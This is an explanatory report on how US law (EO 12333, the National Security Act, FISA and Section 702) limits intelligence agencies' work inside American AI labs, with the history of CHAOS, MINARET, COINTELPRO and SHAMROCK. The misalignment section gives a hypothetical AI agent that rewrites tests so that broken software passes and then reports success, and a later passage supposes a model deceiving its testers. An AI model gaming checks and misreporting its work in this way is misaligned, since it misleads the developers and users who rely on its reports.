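# Legal limits on US intelligence agencies' role inside American AI developers

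## The agencies, the AI developers and the terms the law uses

The United States divides intelligence work among several agencies. Some, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gather information about the rest of the world. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is also a police force, leads intelligence work inside the country. Congress, presidents and attorneys general have built up this division since 1947, largely to stop agencies from using foreign spying powers on Americans.

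The division now matters for artificial intelligence. Private American companies build many of the world's most capable AI systems, and parts of the government want to test those systems and protect them from foreign spies. Another danger is that an AI system may act against the intentions of the company that made it, even with no spies involved. Whether the law lets an intelligence agency help watch for that depends a good deal on legal definitions and on which agency it is.

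### What the agencies do

Eighteen government bodies make up what officials call the intelligence community. *Members of the IC*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists two independent agencies, nine bodies in the Defense Department and seven in other departments or agencies. Their common charter is *Executive Order 12333*, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 and George W. Bush revised in 2008.

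The CIA, one of the two independent agencies, collects foreign intelligence, especially from human sources. It is normally the agency that carries out covert action (secret efforts to influence events abroad). It may also work against foreign spies, but it may not take on any "internal security functions" inside the United States.

The NSA collects signals intelligence by intercepting and analyzing communications and other electronic signals. It is part of the Defense Department, which the NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* page now calls the Department of War, and it sends staff into hostile areas to support troops. It also protects national security systems, the networks that the government uses for classified, military and intelligence work, and its director is the "national manager" for them. The 2008 text of the order gave the director that title, and President Trump signed a policy conferring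 it again in June 2026, as Edwards reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). This protective work gives the NSA a reason to talk openly with American technology companies.

The FBI is part of the Justice Department and answers to the Attorney General. Under the White House order, its director coordinates counterintelligence and the secret use of human sources inside the United States, while the CIA's director does the same abroad. FBI agents also investigate ordinary crimes, and the order does not affect that work.

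The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) formally heads the intelligence community, advises the president and oversees the intelligence budget. The director's office runs no spies and may collect information only openly or from public sources. Its influence comes from setting priorities and from its right, under the U.S. Code (2021), to see what the other agencies have collected. Department heads keep their own legal responsibilities whatever the director wants. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director on July 28, 2026, by 51 votes to 47. Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026) reports that the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced that same day that staff numbers had fallen by about 30% in a few weeks. The DNI would therefore have a much smaller office for coordinating any work on AI.

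### The developers and their models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them. Training adjusts a model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model performs well. Once training ends, the weights more or less are the model, so a thief who copies them gets the product without paying for the training. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June 2026 presidential directive that requires agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centers that run them, against foreign adversaries.

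Misalignment is a different problem, in which a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent to repair some software so that it passes a set of tests. The agent, failing to find the fault, might rewrite the tests so that any software would pass them, then report that the job is done. This could happen without any theft, and without a criminal or foreign government directing the agent. The harm in this example is small, but the same kind of behavior would be more worrying in a more capable system with wider access, such as one that runs a company's security monitoring.

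### Who is a US person

The law limits what agencies may do with information about a "US person" much more tightly than what they may do with information about anybody else, and the term covers companies. Section 3.5(k) of the White House order has four categories:

- a US citizen;
- a foreigner "known by the intelligence element concerned to be" a permanent resident;
- an unincorporated association "substantially composed of" citizens or permanent residents;
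- a corporation incorporated in the United States, unless it is "directed and controlled by a foreign government or governments".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are US persons because they are American corporations and no foreign government controls them. An agency that wants to keep a file on Anthropic's training plans must therefore follow rules the Attorney General has approved.

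Foreign ownership alone does not change this. If a private Japanese firm bought an American lab outright, the lab would still be a US person, because the test is whether a foreign government controls it. A company incorporated abroad, such as Mistral in France, is not a US person.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs wiretaps and searches for intelligence purposes inside the country, defines "US person" slightly differently. As it stands in the U.S. Code, an American corporation loses that status if it is part of a foreign government or faction, or if a foreign government openly acknowledges directing and controlling it. A lab secretly controlled by a foreign government would therefore stop being a US person under the executive order but remain one under FISA. It could still be surveilled under FISA, because the act separately treats any entity that a foreign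 government directs and controls as a "foreign power", and foreign powers are the act's main targets.

Foreign employees are the more common case, since American labs hire engineers from around the world. An engineer with permanent residence is a US person (under the order, only once the agency knows of that status), and an engineer on a temporary work visa is not. FISA lets the government treat the visa holder as an "agent of a foreign power" more readily. For a citizen or permanent resident, the main route requires that the person knowingly gather intelligence in secret for a foreign power, in a way that involves or may involve a crime. For a visa holder, it can be enough to act on behalf of a foreign power that spies in the United States against American interests, when the circumstances indicate that the person may take part in such spying. This second test requires no crime or proof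 of knowledge, but it does require a tie to the foreign power, so a foreign passport alone is never sufficient. The employer remains a US person whatever the status of its staff.

### Foreign intelligence and counterintelligence

Section 3.5 of the White House order also defines the two things that intelligence agencies chiefly produce.

Foreign intelligence is information "relating to the capabilities, intentions, or activities of" foreign governments or their parts, foreign organizations, foreign persons or international terrorists.

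Counterintelligence covers both the information an agency gathers and the actions it takes to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" espionage, sabotage, assassination and other intelligence activities. The espionage or other targeted activity must be conducted "for or on behalf of foreign powers, organizations, or persons", their agents, or international terrorist groups or activities.

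Both definitions require a foreign link or international terrorism. If Chinese intelligence officers try to steal a lab's weights, countering them is counterintelligence. If an American rival tries it with no foreign help, the attempt may well be a federal crime, and the FBI can investigate it in its law enforcement role, but it is not a counterintelligence matter. The AI agent that rewrote its own tests fits neither definition because, even if its actions could be called sabotage, it did not act for anyone abroad.

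Information can also count as foreign intelligence under the order with only a slight foreign connection. The order does not define "foreign person". If the phrase means anyone who is not a US person, then the order, read literally, treats information about the daily work of a visa-holding engineer in San Francisco as foreign intelligence. FISA's equivalent term is narrower. It covers information that bears on such things as attack, sabotage or spying by a foreign power or its agent, and information that concerns a foreign power or territory and relates to defense or foreign affairs.

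Section 3.5(f) of the order defines intelligence as something that "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, while most of the neighboring definitions use "means". A government lawyer could argue that "includes" leaves room for a third kind of intelligence, and could cite section 3.5(i), which extends national intelligence to "any other matter bearing on United States national or homeland security". But that clause sorts material that is already intelligence, mainly to determine what the DNI may see, so it seems a weak basis for collecting anything new about an American company.

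A president could not remove the foreign link everywhere by editing the order, because Congress has put nearly the same definitions into statute, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023). The statutory definition of counterintelligence is if anything slightly narrower, since the only purpose it lists is to "protect against" the hostile acts, and it does not mention deceiving or exploiting the people behind them.

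### Six things an agency might do in a lab

"Involvement" by an intelligence agency could mean anything from a phone call to a raid, and the law treats these very differently. Six kinds of involvement cover most of what people have proposed or feared.

1. Give warnings and advice. An agency tells a developer that a foreign service is after its weights, or how to secure a data center. The White House order tells agency heads to help share intelligence with private companies, as law or the president directs.
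2. Test a model that the company hands over. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, whose title Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, gives as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", encourages this. Developers are to give the government 30 days with a model before release, where earlier drafts had 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The NSA now has a part in such testing.
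3. Station staff at the company. Officers with a desk in the lab could watch training runs, read internal test results and question researchers, which goes well beyond examining a finished model.
4. Compel records or communications. The government serves a legal demand on the company for, say, training logs, employees' emails or customers' conversations with a chatbot.
5. Collect secretly. An agency taps the lab's lines, breaks into its network or recruits an employee as a source.
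6. Order work to stop. An official forbids a training run or a release.

A company can refuse advice, testing and resident officers, although one that sells to the government may not feel very free to do so. It cannot refuse a valid demand for records, and it has no chance to refuse secret collection. Consent also changes how the law classifies an act. Under section 3.5(c) of the order, intercepting an electronic communication counts as "electronic surveillance" only if no party to the communication has consented.

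Requiring work to stop differs from the other activities because it is regulation and yields no information. The order assigns the CIA, the NSA and the FBI's intelligence branches the duties of collecting, analyzing, sharing and protecting. None of these duties is a power to command a private company, so an agency that wanted to halt a training run would need authority from another source.

### Four kinds of legal limit

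An agency "may not" do one of these things if any of four kinds of rule forbids it. The four are listed here in order of rank, and a lower one cannot authorize what a higher one forbids.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constitution | The Fourth Amendment, against unreasonable searches and seizures | Congress and the states together, by amendment | Courts can stop the practice |
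| Statute | The National Security Act of 1947; FISA | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Courts can act, and some breaches are crimes |
| Executive order | Executive Order 12333 | The president alone | Reports and discipline inside the executive branch |
| Agency procedure | The NSA's rules on information about US persons | The agency or its department, with the Attorney General's approval | Reports and discipline inside the executive branch |

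In practice, the important distinction is between statutes and executive orders. The White House order does not authorize anything that violates the Constitution or a statute, and under its closing section it creates no rights that private parties can enforce in court. If the NSA broke the order in its dealings with OpenAI, the company could not sue on that ground. It would need to show that the agency had also broken a statute or the Constitution.

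Most of the detailed protection for American companies is in Executive Order 12333 and the procedures beneath it, which the executive branch can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Revisions have not always loosened that protection. Bush's 2008 revision mostly changed Part 1, which assigns the agencies their roles, and made few changes to Part 2, which holds the restrictions, according to ODNI's *CLPO Information Paper on 2008 Revision to EO 12333*. Statutes are harder to change, but some of the powers they grant expire unless Congress renews them. Section 702 of FISA, which let agencies compel American providers to hand over foreigners' communications without individual court orders, lapsed in June 2026 because Congress did not renew it, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Trump's next intelligence chief* (July 2026).

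Procedures are the least known of the four, but they are the ones analysts work from. Every member of the intelligence community must have a set, according to ODNI's *Executive Order 12333 Intelligence Activities Procedures Approved by the Attorney General* (2021). The NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) is the Defense Department's 2016 manual with the NSA's name replacing general references to defense intelligence agencies. An agency drafts or adopts its procedures but cannot issue them until the Attorney General, after consulting the DNI, approves them. If the agency and the Attorney General disagree about policy, the dispute goes to the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior security officials. If the Attorney General objects on legal grounds, the agency has no such appeal, and the refusal stands unless the president intervenes.

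## 1947 to 1976: the ban on CIA internal security work and how it was broken

The oldest statutory limit is a clause in the National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA. It provided that the agency "shall have no police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal security functions". The clause is still in force at 50 U.S.C. 3036(d)(1), in almost the same words, as PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense* shows. The current text names the CIA's director instead of the agency, which probably changes nothing. *Central Intelligence Agency*, a page on the intelligence community's public website, applies the ban to both.

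### What the clause covers

The first three items are fairly clear. A CIA officer cannot arrest an engineer or subpoena a lab's training logs. "Internal security functions" is harder because the Act does not define the phrase. Congress took the wording almost unchanged from a 1946 presidential directive that governed the CIA's predecessor. *The Sources of CIA Authority*, a chapter of the Rockefeller Commission's 1975 report on the CIA's domestic activities, found that nobody had specifically discussed the phrase in the hearings or debates.

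Representative Clarence Brown, an Ohio Republican, supported the ban on CIA internal security work because he did not want any president to have "a gestapo of his own". Members also wanted to keep the new agency out of the FBI's jurisdiction. Congress wrote the CIA's functions and prohibitions into a statute, so a president could not change them alone.

Congress meant to allow the CIA some contact with American companies. At a closed hearing, Allen Dulles, who later ran the agency, pointed out that American businesses sent people all over the world and that these people came home knowing a great deal. Representative Manasco of Alabama agreed that CIA officers could go to Chicago and talk to the presidents of machinery firms with offices abroad, although the committee did not want the officers collecting information about Americans. By the same reasoning, a CIA officer may ask an OpenAI executive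 what she learned about Chinese labs at a conference in Singapore.

The Rockefeller Commission's *Legal Analysis* judged an activity by its main purpose. Under this test, the clause forbids CIA work that mainly aims to prosecute crimes or to protect against civil disorder or domestic insurrection. If the main aim is foreign intelligence or the CIA's own security, the agency may act within limits, even where a police force might do the same thing. The commission therefore thought that the CIA could pass on evidence of crime that it came across by chance, and could lend technical expertise to law enforcement agencies as long as it did not actively take part in their work.

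One weakness of this test is that the agency describes its own purpose. Another is that some work falls between the two categories. Suppose a developer asked the CIA to help find out why a model was deceiving its testers, with no foreign power involved. The work would not involve prosecuting a crime or putting down a riot, so the commission's account of forbidden work does not clearly cover it. But the commission also held that everything the CIA does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence. This work would not, so the CIA would lack authority to help even if the ban did not apply.

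The commission could not determine whether the CIA was allowed to collect foreign intelligence secretly inside the United States, because the Act neither authorized nor prohibited it. The commission found few, if any, authoritative court decisions on the Act, and its own interpretation was not legally binding.

### The NSA had no such clause

President Truman created the NSA in October 1952 with a top secret memorandum, without a vote in Congress. Much of what the public knows about the agency's first decades comes from a Senate investigation that Frank Church of Idaho led in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* reports the NSA general counsel's view that no statute controlled, limited or defined the agency's signals intelligence work. The agency had an internal policy against intercepting communications wholly within the United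 States. Congress has since regulated some of its surveillance, chiefly through FISA in 1978, but has never enacted a clause for the NSA like the one that bars the CIA from internal security work.

The clause led the CIA to withdraw from one drug investigation. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau believed that dealers were arranging shipments to New York from a telephone booth in Grand Central Station. The bureau decided that it could not legally tap the booth, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits that carried the calls. The NSA brought in CIA operators in late 1972, partly because it did not want young military staff to see the American names on its list. Within months the CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, concluded that this was law enforcement and outside the agency's charter, and the CIA pulled out. The NSA continued until June 1973, stopping after its own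 review, which began only once the CIA had left.

### CHAOS and MINARET

The clause restrained the CIA much less when presidents pressed for results. In August 1967, Lyndon Johnson wanted to know whether foreigners were behind the protests and riots of the time, so the CIA's director, Richard Helms, set up a group to find out. The Rockefeller Commission's *Special Operations Group* describes this effort, which became Operation CHAOS. Investigating foreign influence was arguably the CIA's job, but the group could not do it without learning who the American protesters were and whom they knew. The CIA repeatedly found no significant foreign connection, but the White House, under Johnson and then Richard Nixon, concluded that the agency had not looked hard enough.

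CHAOS eventually had 52 staff. They compiled about 13,000 files, including files on 7,200 American citizens, and an index of more than 300,000 people and organizations. One file was on Grove Press, a company that had published a book by Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union. Analysts also collected reviews of a risqué film the company had produced.

In February 1969, Helms sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a study with a section on American students, and noted that this subject was "not within the charter" of the CIA. The commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the agency's general counsel about CHAOS.

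The CIA closed the operation in March 1974. The commission judged the operation's declared aim proper, but found that the agency had exceeded its legal authority by gathering far more domestic material than that aim required. It also found that the agency had used agents on three occasions to report on strictly domestic matters. The commission proposed a statutory amendment expressly confining the CIA to foreign intelligence, but Congress never adopted it. The commission also proposed an executive order against collecting information on Americans' domestic activities. President Ford issued an order with restrictions of that kind in February 1976, and Executive Order 12333 is a later successor to it.

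Meanwhile, the NSA was searching international calls and telegrams for foreign influence. Other agencies gave it "watch lists" of names, and its analysts picked out messages to, from or about those people. The first lists, in the early 1960s, covered travel to Cuba and threats to the president. The lists grew after the Army asked in October 1967 for evidence of foreign control over peace and Black Power groups. By 1973 about 1,200 American names had appeared on the civil disturbance list, and the FBI had supplied roughly 950 of them.

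In 1969 the NSA gave this interception work the code name MINARET and told its staff to keep the agency's name off the reports. It sent out about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973. One intercepted message mentioned a senator's wife, and others discussed a peace concert. The Church Committee found no evidence in this material of significant foreign support for domestic dissidents.

MINARET ended because of a Supreme Court ruling in an unrelated case. In June 1972 the Court held that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups in the name of national security, but left open what it needs to wiretap foreign powers. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA in October 1973 that the ruling made the watch lists legally questionable. NSA officials also feared that a criminal trial would expose the lists, and they dropped the American names that autumn. The committee warned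 that the executive branch could order the NSA to resume the practice at any time because no statute expressly forbade it. Congress addressed that gap with FISA.

### COINTELPRO

The FBI needed no exemption from a ban on internal security work, which was its job. Between 1956 and 1971 it ran COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", to disrupt political groups it considered dangerous. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) list five parts, with these targets:

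- the Communist Party (1956–71);
- the Socialist Workers Party (1961–69);
- "white hate" groups (1964–71);
- "black nationalist" groups (1967–71);
- the New Left (1968–71).

According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), FBI agents turned methods they had used on Soviet spies against Americans, including writing anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. The committee thought "counterintelligence" might have been a fair name for the work if the FBI had only countered the Communist Party as a vehicle for Soviet intelligence. In a parallel campaign, agents mailed Martin Luther King Jr. a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that King took as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. The man who ran FBI intelligence for ten years testified that he never heard anyone, himself included, ask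 whether their actions were lawful.

Attorney General Edward Levi responded to the FBI's COINTELPRO abuses in 1976 with guidelines that tied domestic security investigations to violence and breaches of federal law. These were departmental rules, so a later attorney general could rewrite them. COINTELPRO suggests that keeping the CIA and NSA out of an AI lab is not enough to make it safe, because the FBI, the agency with the clearest right to work domestically, did some of the worst damage.

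### SHAMROCK

In the fourth program, private companies handed over the messages. Military censors had read international telegrams during the Second World War and Army intelligence had received copies of the foreign ones it wanted, but this access was about to end with the war. On August 18, 1945, the Army sent two men to New York to ask the main carriers to let it keep copying foreign governments' telegrams.

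The Church Committee learned from Army papers that an ITT official had refused the Army's request outright. Western Union agreed, unless the Attorney General ruled the practice illegal. Army representatives then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one refusing. ITT's president agreed that same day, on the condition that the Attorney General found the practice legal. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

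Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled a telegram from divulging its contents, and the companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Executives also feared that the telegraph workers' union would find out and report them. They were willing to ignore the lawyers if the Attorney General promised to protect them. The committee found no record of such a promise, but all three companies were taking part by early October.

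The companies kept asking for protection from prosecution. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal, speaking for President Truman, assured ITT and RCA that they would not face federal prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to get Congress to relax section 605. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, but not unanimously, and the Defense Department did not want a floor debate, so the bill died. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949. As far as the Church Committee could tell, the companies never asked again, and the program ran for another 26 years.

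At first, government staff sorted much of the traffic by hand to find the foreign telegrams. RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape in 1963, and by 1964 the NSA could search those tapes electronically, including for Americans on its watch lists. The NSA never told the companies about this, and they never asked. RCA and ITT supplied nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied much less. In the program's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

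Eventually hardly anyone at the companies knew why the arrangement existed. In 1968 a vice president of Western Union's international company came across an NSA microfilm machine in the transmission room. An official asked the NSA's courier, who could not explain the basis for the arrangement. None of the companies could produce a written agreement. Snider (1999), who questioned their executives as a lawyer for the Church Committee, writes in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* that they all denied their companies had received any payment or favor. He accepted that they had acted out of patriotism.

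Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on May 15, 1975. The NSA said the program no longer produced much and that the risk of exposure had grown. Snider advised the committee not to name the companies, since lawsuits and embarrassment would discourage other firms from helping. The chief counsel replied that the companies had owed their customers privacy. Ford telephoned senators and Levi appealed to them in person, but the committee voted to publish, and Church read out the names on November 6. People who believed the program had violated their rights later sued the companies.

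The committee concluded in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* that taking Americans' telegrams unrelated to foreign targets had violated section 605. The committee's chapter on the NSA left open whether the section also barred taking telegrams for foreign intelligence, and no court considered the government's use of the programs during the committee's inquiry. Democracy Now! credits the committee's work with leading Congress to pass FISA. Snider, who later became the CIA's inspector general, recalls that agencies also began to put their agreements with companies in writing and have responsible officials sign them.

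### How far the comparison holds for AI companies

A developer that lets the NSA test a model is in a much better legal position than ITT was. ITT handed over other people's telegrams, which section 605 required carriers to keep private. A model is the developer's own property, and section 605 protects only communications. The developer also bears much of the risk it agrees to, because it would lose the most if the government let the weights leak. And the testing is now done under a published executive order, whereas only two or three people in each telegraph company knew about SHAMROCK.

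The comparison becomes much closer if the developer also shares records of how people use the model. Some misbehavior may appear only in real work, so testers might most want transcripts of AI agents working for customers. A company that secretly handed these over would be doing very nearly what RCA did. Even the weights may contain some of other people's words, because models can memorize fragments of their training data.

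The problems seen in SHAMROCK could also arise in a voluntary arrangement that involves no customer messages. An official could tell one lab that its rivals have already agreed, as the Army did with ITT. The agency could also find new uses for what it receives. For example, a developer might give the NSA a model so that the agency can measure its hacking ability, and the NSA might later use its copy to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. That might be lawful, and the developer might not mind, but the developer would have little reason to expect the NSA to disclose the new use. A written agreement could limit what the agency does with the model and say when it must delete its copy. The telegraph companies repeatedly asked for protection from prosecution, but apparently never for a limit on what the government did with the telegrams.

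## 1978: the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and what it can reach in an AI company

The Supreme Court case that ended the NSA's watch lists began with the bombing of a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Federal agents had overheard one of the three defendants, Lawrence Plamondon, on wiretaps that Attorney General John Mitchell had approved without a warrant. The government argued that it didn't need one because the president had a duty to protect the country from subversion. District Judge Damon Keith disagreed and ordered prosecutors to give the defense the recordings. Lawyers call the case, *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), *Keith*.

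All eight justices who took part ruled against the government. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the officials who investigate threats should not alone decide whom to wiretap, particularly when "domestic security" is vague enough to cover political dissent. Powell left open the rules for wiretapping foreign powers and said Congress might set a looser standard for domestic security warrants than for ordinary criminal ones.

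Congress regulated foreign intelligence surveillance in FISA, which became law in October 1978, but it has never created the looser warrant for domestic security cases that Keith left it free to create. Under Keith, a danger that arises entirely inside an American AI company is a domestic matter. To wiretap the company over it, investigators would need an ordinary criminal warrant, which requires evidence of a crime.

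### How the government gets a wiretap order

FISA created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose members are ordinary federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. Title I of the act requires the court's approval for most "electronic surveillance" inside the country. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title defines that term to include collecting the contents of a wire communication to or from anyone in the United States, if the collection happens in the country and no party consents. The term also covers planting a microphone in an office where people reasonably expect privacy.

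An application goes through these steps:

1. A federal officer, usually from the FBI, identifies or describes the target and swears to the facts behind the request. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists the other contents, including the kind of communications the officer wants and how long the surveillance will last.
2. A senior national security official certifies that the information sought is foreign intelligence information, and that normal investigative methods could not reasonably get it.
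3. The Attorney General, or one of a few senior deputies, approves the application.
4. A judge reads it without hearing from the target. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses or is about to use each phone, account or place on the list.
5. The judge checks the government's plan for limiting what it keeps about Americans, and can change the order before signing it.

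*United States v. Falvey* (1982) describes nearly the same sequence. In that case, a federal court in New York upheld the act against a challenge by defendants accused of smuggling guns to Irish republicans. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days, but the facts must already meet the act's tests.

The government can use the act even when foreign intelligence is not its only aim. Until 2001, courts and the Justice Department generally read the act as requiring foreign intelligence to be the main aim. Congress then changed the wording to "a significant purpose". The surveillance court still tried to keep some separation between intelligence officers and prosecutors, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears its appeals, rejected those restrictions in November 2002. These changes help the FBI in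 a case of stolen model weights, where agents would want both to learn what a foreign service is after and to arrest the thief.

An American target gets some extra protection. As the first section explained, a citizen or permanent resident generally has to know that he or she is spying for a foreign power, while a visa holder need not. There are other differences:

| Question | Citizen, permanent resident or American company | Engineer on a temporary visa |
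| --- | --- | --- |
| How closely must information about the target bear on a foreign threat, defense or foreign affairs? | It must be "necessary" | It need only "relate" |
| How does the judge check the senior official's certificate? | It must not be clearly wrong | The application must contain it |
| Can lawful speech be the only ground? | No | The act has no such rule |
| How long can a first order last? | 90 days, for an agent of a foreign power | One year |

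The last figure is recent. Notes to the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* section show that Congress raised it from 120 days in 2024.

The act's rule on speech dates from the original 1978 text, printed in the Statutes at Large, which says that no US person may count as a foreign power or its agent "solely upon the basis of activities protected by the first amendment". An American engineer who writes essays urging labs to share their models with China could not become a target for the essays alone. But because of the word "solely", the FBI could cite the essays in an application alongside evidence of secret payments.

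Wiretaps also pick up people who have done nothing wrong. The act's "minimization procedures" limit what an agency collects, keeps and passes on about US persons who have not consented. If an agent listening to one engineer hears another discuss the lab's next product, the FBI generally may not circulate that information in a form that identifies the second engineer or the lab, since the lab is also a US person. Exceptions cover identities needed to understand foreign intelligence and evidence of a crime.

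### Searches and company records

FISA originally covered surveillance but not physical searches. Congress added searches in 1994 as Title III, which requires much the same application and the same finding of probable cause about the target. The judge must also find probable cause that the target owns, uses or possesses the property, or that it is on its way to or from the target. Because use is enough, an order against an engineer could cover a desk and laptop that belong to the employer, even if the company is not suspected of anything. Agents can also copy stored files under this title, and normally nobody tells the target.

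A separate title of FISA covers business records. For almost two decades, it gave the government by far its broadest FISA power over companies. Under the Patriot Act of 2001, the FBI could ask the court to order anyone to produce "any tangible things" relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. Such an order could have covered a lab's training logs, personnel files and access records if they were relevant.

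Congress let that version expire. Since March 15, 2020, the title has read as it did on October 25, 2001, the day before the Patriot Act became law, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The wider power is still available for investigations that had begun by the 2020 date and for investigations of offenses that had begun or happened by then. The older text covers only transport companies, hotels and similar lodging, vehicle rental firms and storage facilities. It also requires specific facts that give reason to believe the records concern a foreign power or its agent.

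An AI developer is none of these. The case for a data center might be stronger, since the old text defines a storage facility as a business that provides space for "goods or materials", and some data centers rent out space for customers' own servers. Even then, the FBI would get the data center's records about a suspected agent, such as who visited the server cage and when, but would need a search order for the contents of the servers.

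Title IV of FISA also lets the court authorize agents to record whom an account contacts and when, but not what anyone writes. The court does not have to find probable cause. The government must certify that the recording is likely to produce foreign intelligence information that does not concern a US person, or that it is relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or secret foreign intelligence activities. Outside FISA, the FBI can get some customer records with national security letters, which do not require a judge's approval.

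### Section 702 and the companies it covers

The powers described so far require a separate application for each target. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 as part of Title VII, dropped that requirement for foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could authorize a program of collection for up to a year. They sent the court a certification describing how analysts would choose targets, handle Americans' information and search the results. If the court approved it, officials could send American companies "directives" to hand over the communications of particular foreigners, without a judge reviewing the individual names.

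A target under Section 702 had to be a foreigner whom analysts reasonably believed to be outside the United States, but did not have to be a spy or work for a foreign power. ODNI put the number of targets in 2025 at 349,823, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Agencies could not use the section to target anyone inside the United States, including a foreign engineer working in San Francisco on a visa. But if that engineer wrote to a target in Shanghai, the agencies would get the message from the target's account.

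Only an "electronic communication service provider" had to obey a directive. The original definition mainly covered telecommunications carriers, services that let users send or receive electronic communications, services that store or process data for the public, and any other communication service with access to people's communications. In 2022 one company persuaded the surveillance court that it was none of these, and the Court of Review agreed in 2023. The published opinions conceal what the company did, but The New York Times reported that the dispute concerned data centers.

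Congress responded in April 2024 by adding a fifth part to the definition, covering any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempted businesses that serve mainly as hotels, homes, community facilities or places to eat. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and civil liberties groups objected that almost any business has a router, and that the definition also covers a provider's employees and custodians. The government answered that it only wanted to close the gap the courts had found. The Justice Department promised Congress that it would use the new wording only for the kind of company in the court case. That promise is a policy, so a later attorney general could drop it. S. 3893, one of the bills now before Congress, would narrow the definition, according to the Congressional Research Service.

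A cloud host such as Amazon or Microsoft was clearly a covered provider well before 2024, because it stores and processes data for the public. Many developers run their models on rented machines, so the government could in principle have gone to the host instead of the developer, and the host would have had to keep this secret. Whether the host could read what it stored would depend on the encryption.

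No published court decision seems to have settled whether a company that only offers a chatbot is covered. The company's best argument is that it is a party to the conversation. A customer who types a question into an airline's website is writing to the airline, and some courts have held in privacy cases that this does not make the airline a communication service. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose users write to its chatbot.

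The government has a better argument under the part about storage and processing. A chatbot stores users' conversations, takes in their documents, and runs calculations or code on request, which looks much like processing data for the public. If the app also lets users message each other, it is a communication service in the ordinary sense. Even if those arguments failed, the 2024 wording would probably cover the company because it has access to servers that store people's messages. The Justice Department's promise might then be the only obstacle, and its scope is hard for outsiders to judge because the original company's business is still officially secret.

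The large chatbot companies are probably covered, but a directive could give the government only limited access to them. It might require Anthropic to hand over the chats of a Chinese military officer who uses Claude from Beijing to write malware, but not the company's own safety tests, because an American company cannot be a target.

### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 act extended Section 702 only until April 20, 2026. Congress first extended it by ten days. The House then passed a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favor and 22 Republicans against, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. The Senate did not take it up. On April 30 both chambers passed another short extension instead, which cleared the House by 261 to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026).

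On June 5, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block a longer extension, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*. President Trump had by then picked Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the collapse of Democratic support to that choice. All of Title VII, including Section 702, expired on June 12.

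Collection continued regardless, because under the transition rules any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued stays in effect until it expires. The surveillance court had approved the latest program in an opinion and order dated March 17, 2026, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. The 2026 date comes from a senators' letter included in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office.

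Companies that already have directives must still obey them after the repeal. The Congressional Research Service points out that the transition rules preserve both the court's power to enforce directives and the companies' protection from liability, although some commentators thought that providers might refuse to comply or worry that customers could sue them. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, a provider later identified as Yahoo was resisting a directive issued under it, and the court held that it could still order the company to comply.

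A chatbot company that had no directive by June 12 may be in a stronger position. The transition rules save directives "issued" under the old law, but do not clearly allow officials to issue one to a company that had none. The government could reply that the year-long authorization is still in force and includes the power to issue directives. If the question has come before the court, the answer is not public.

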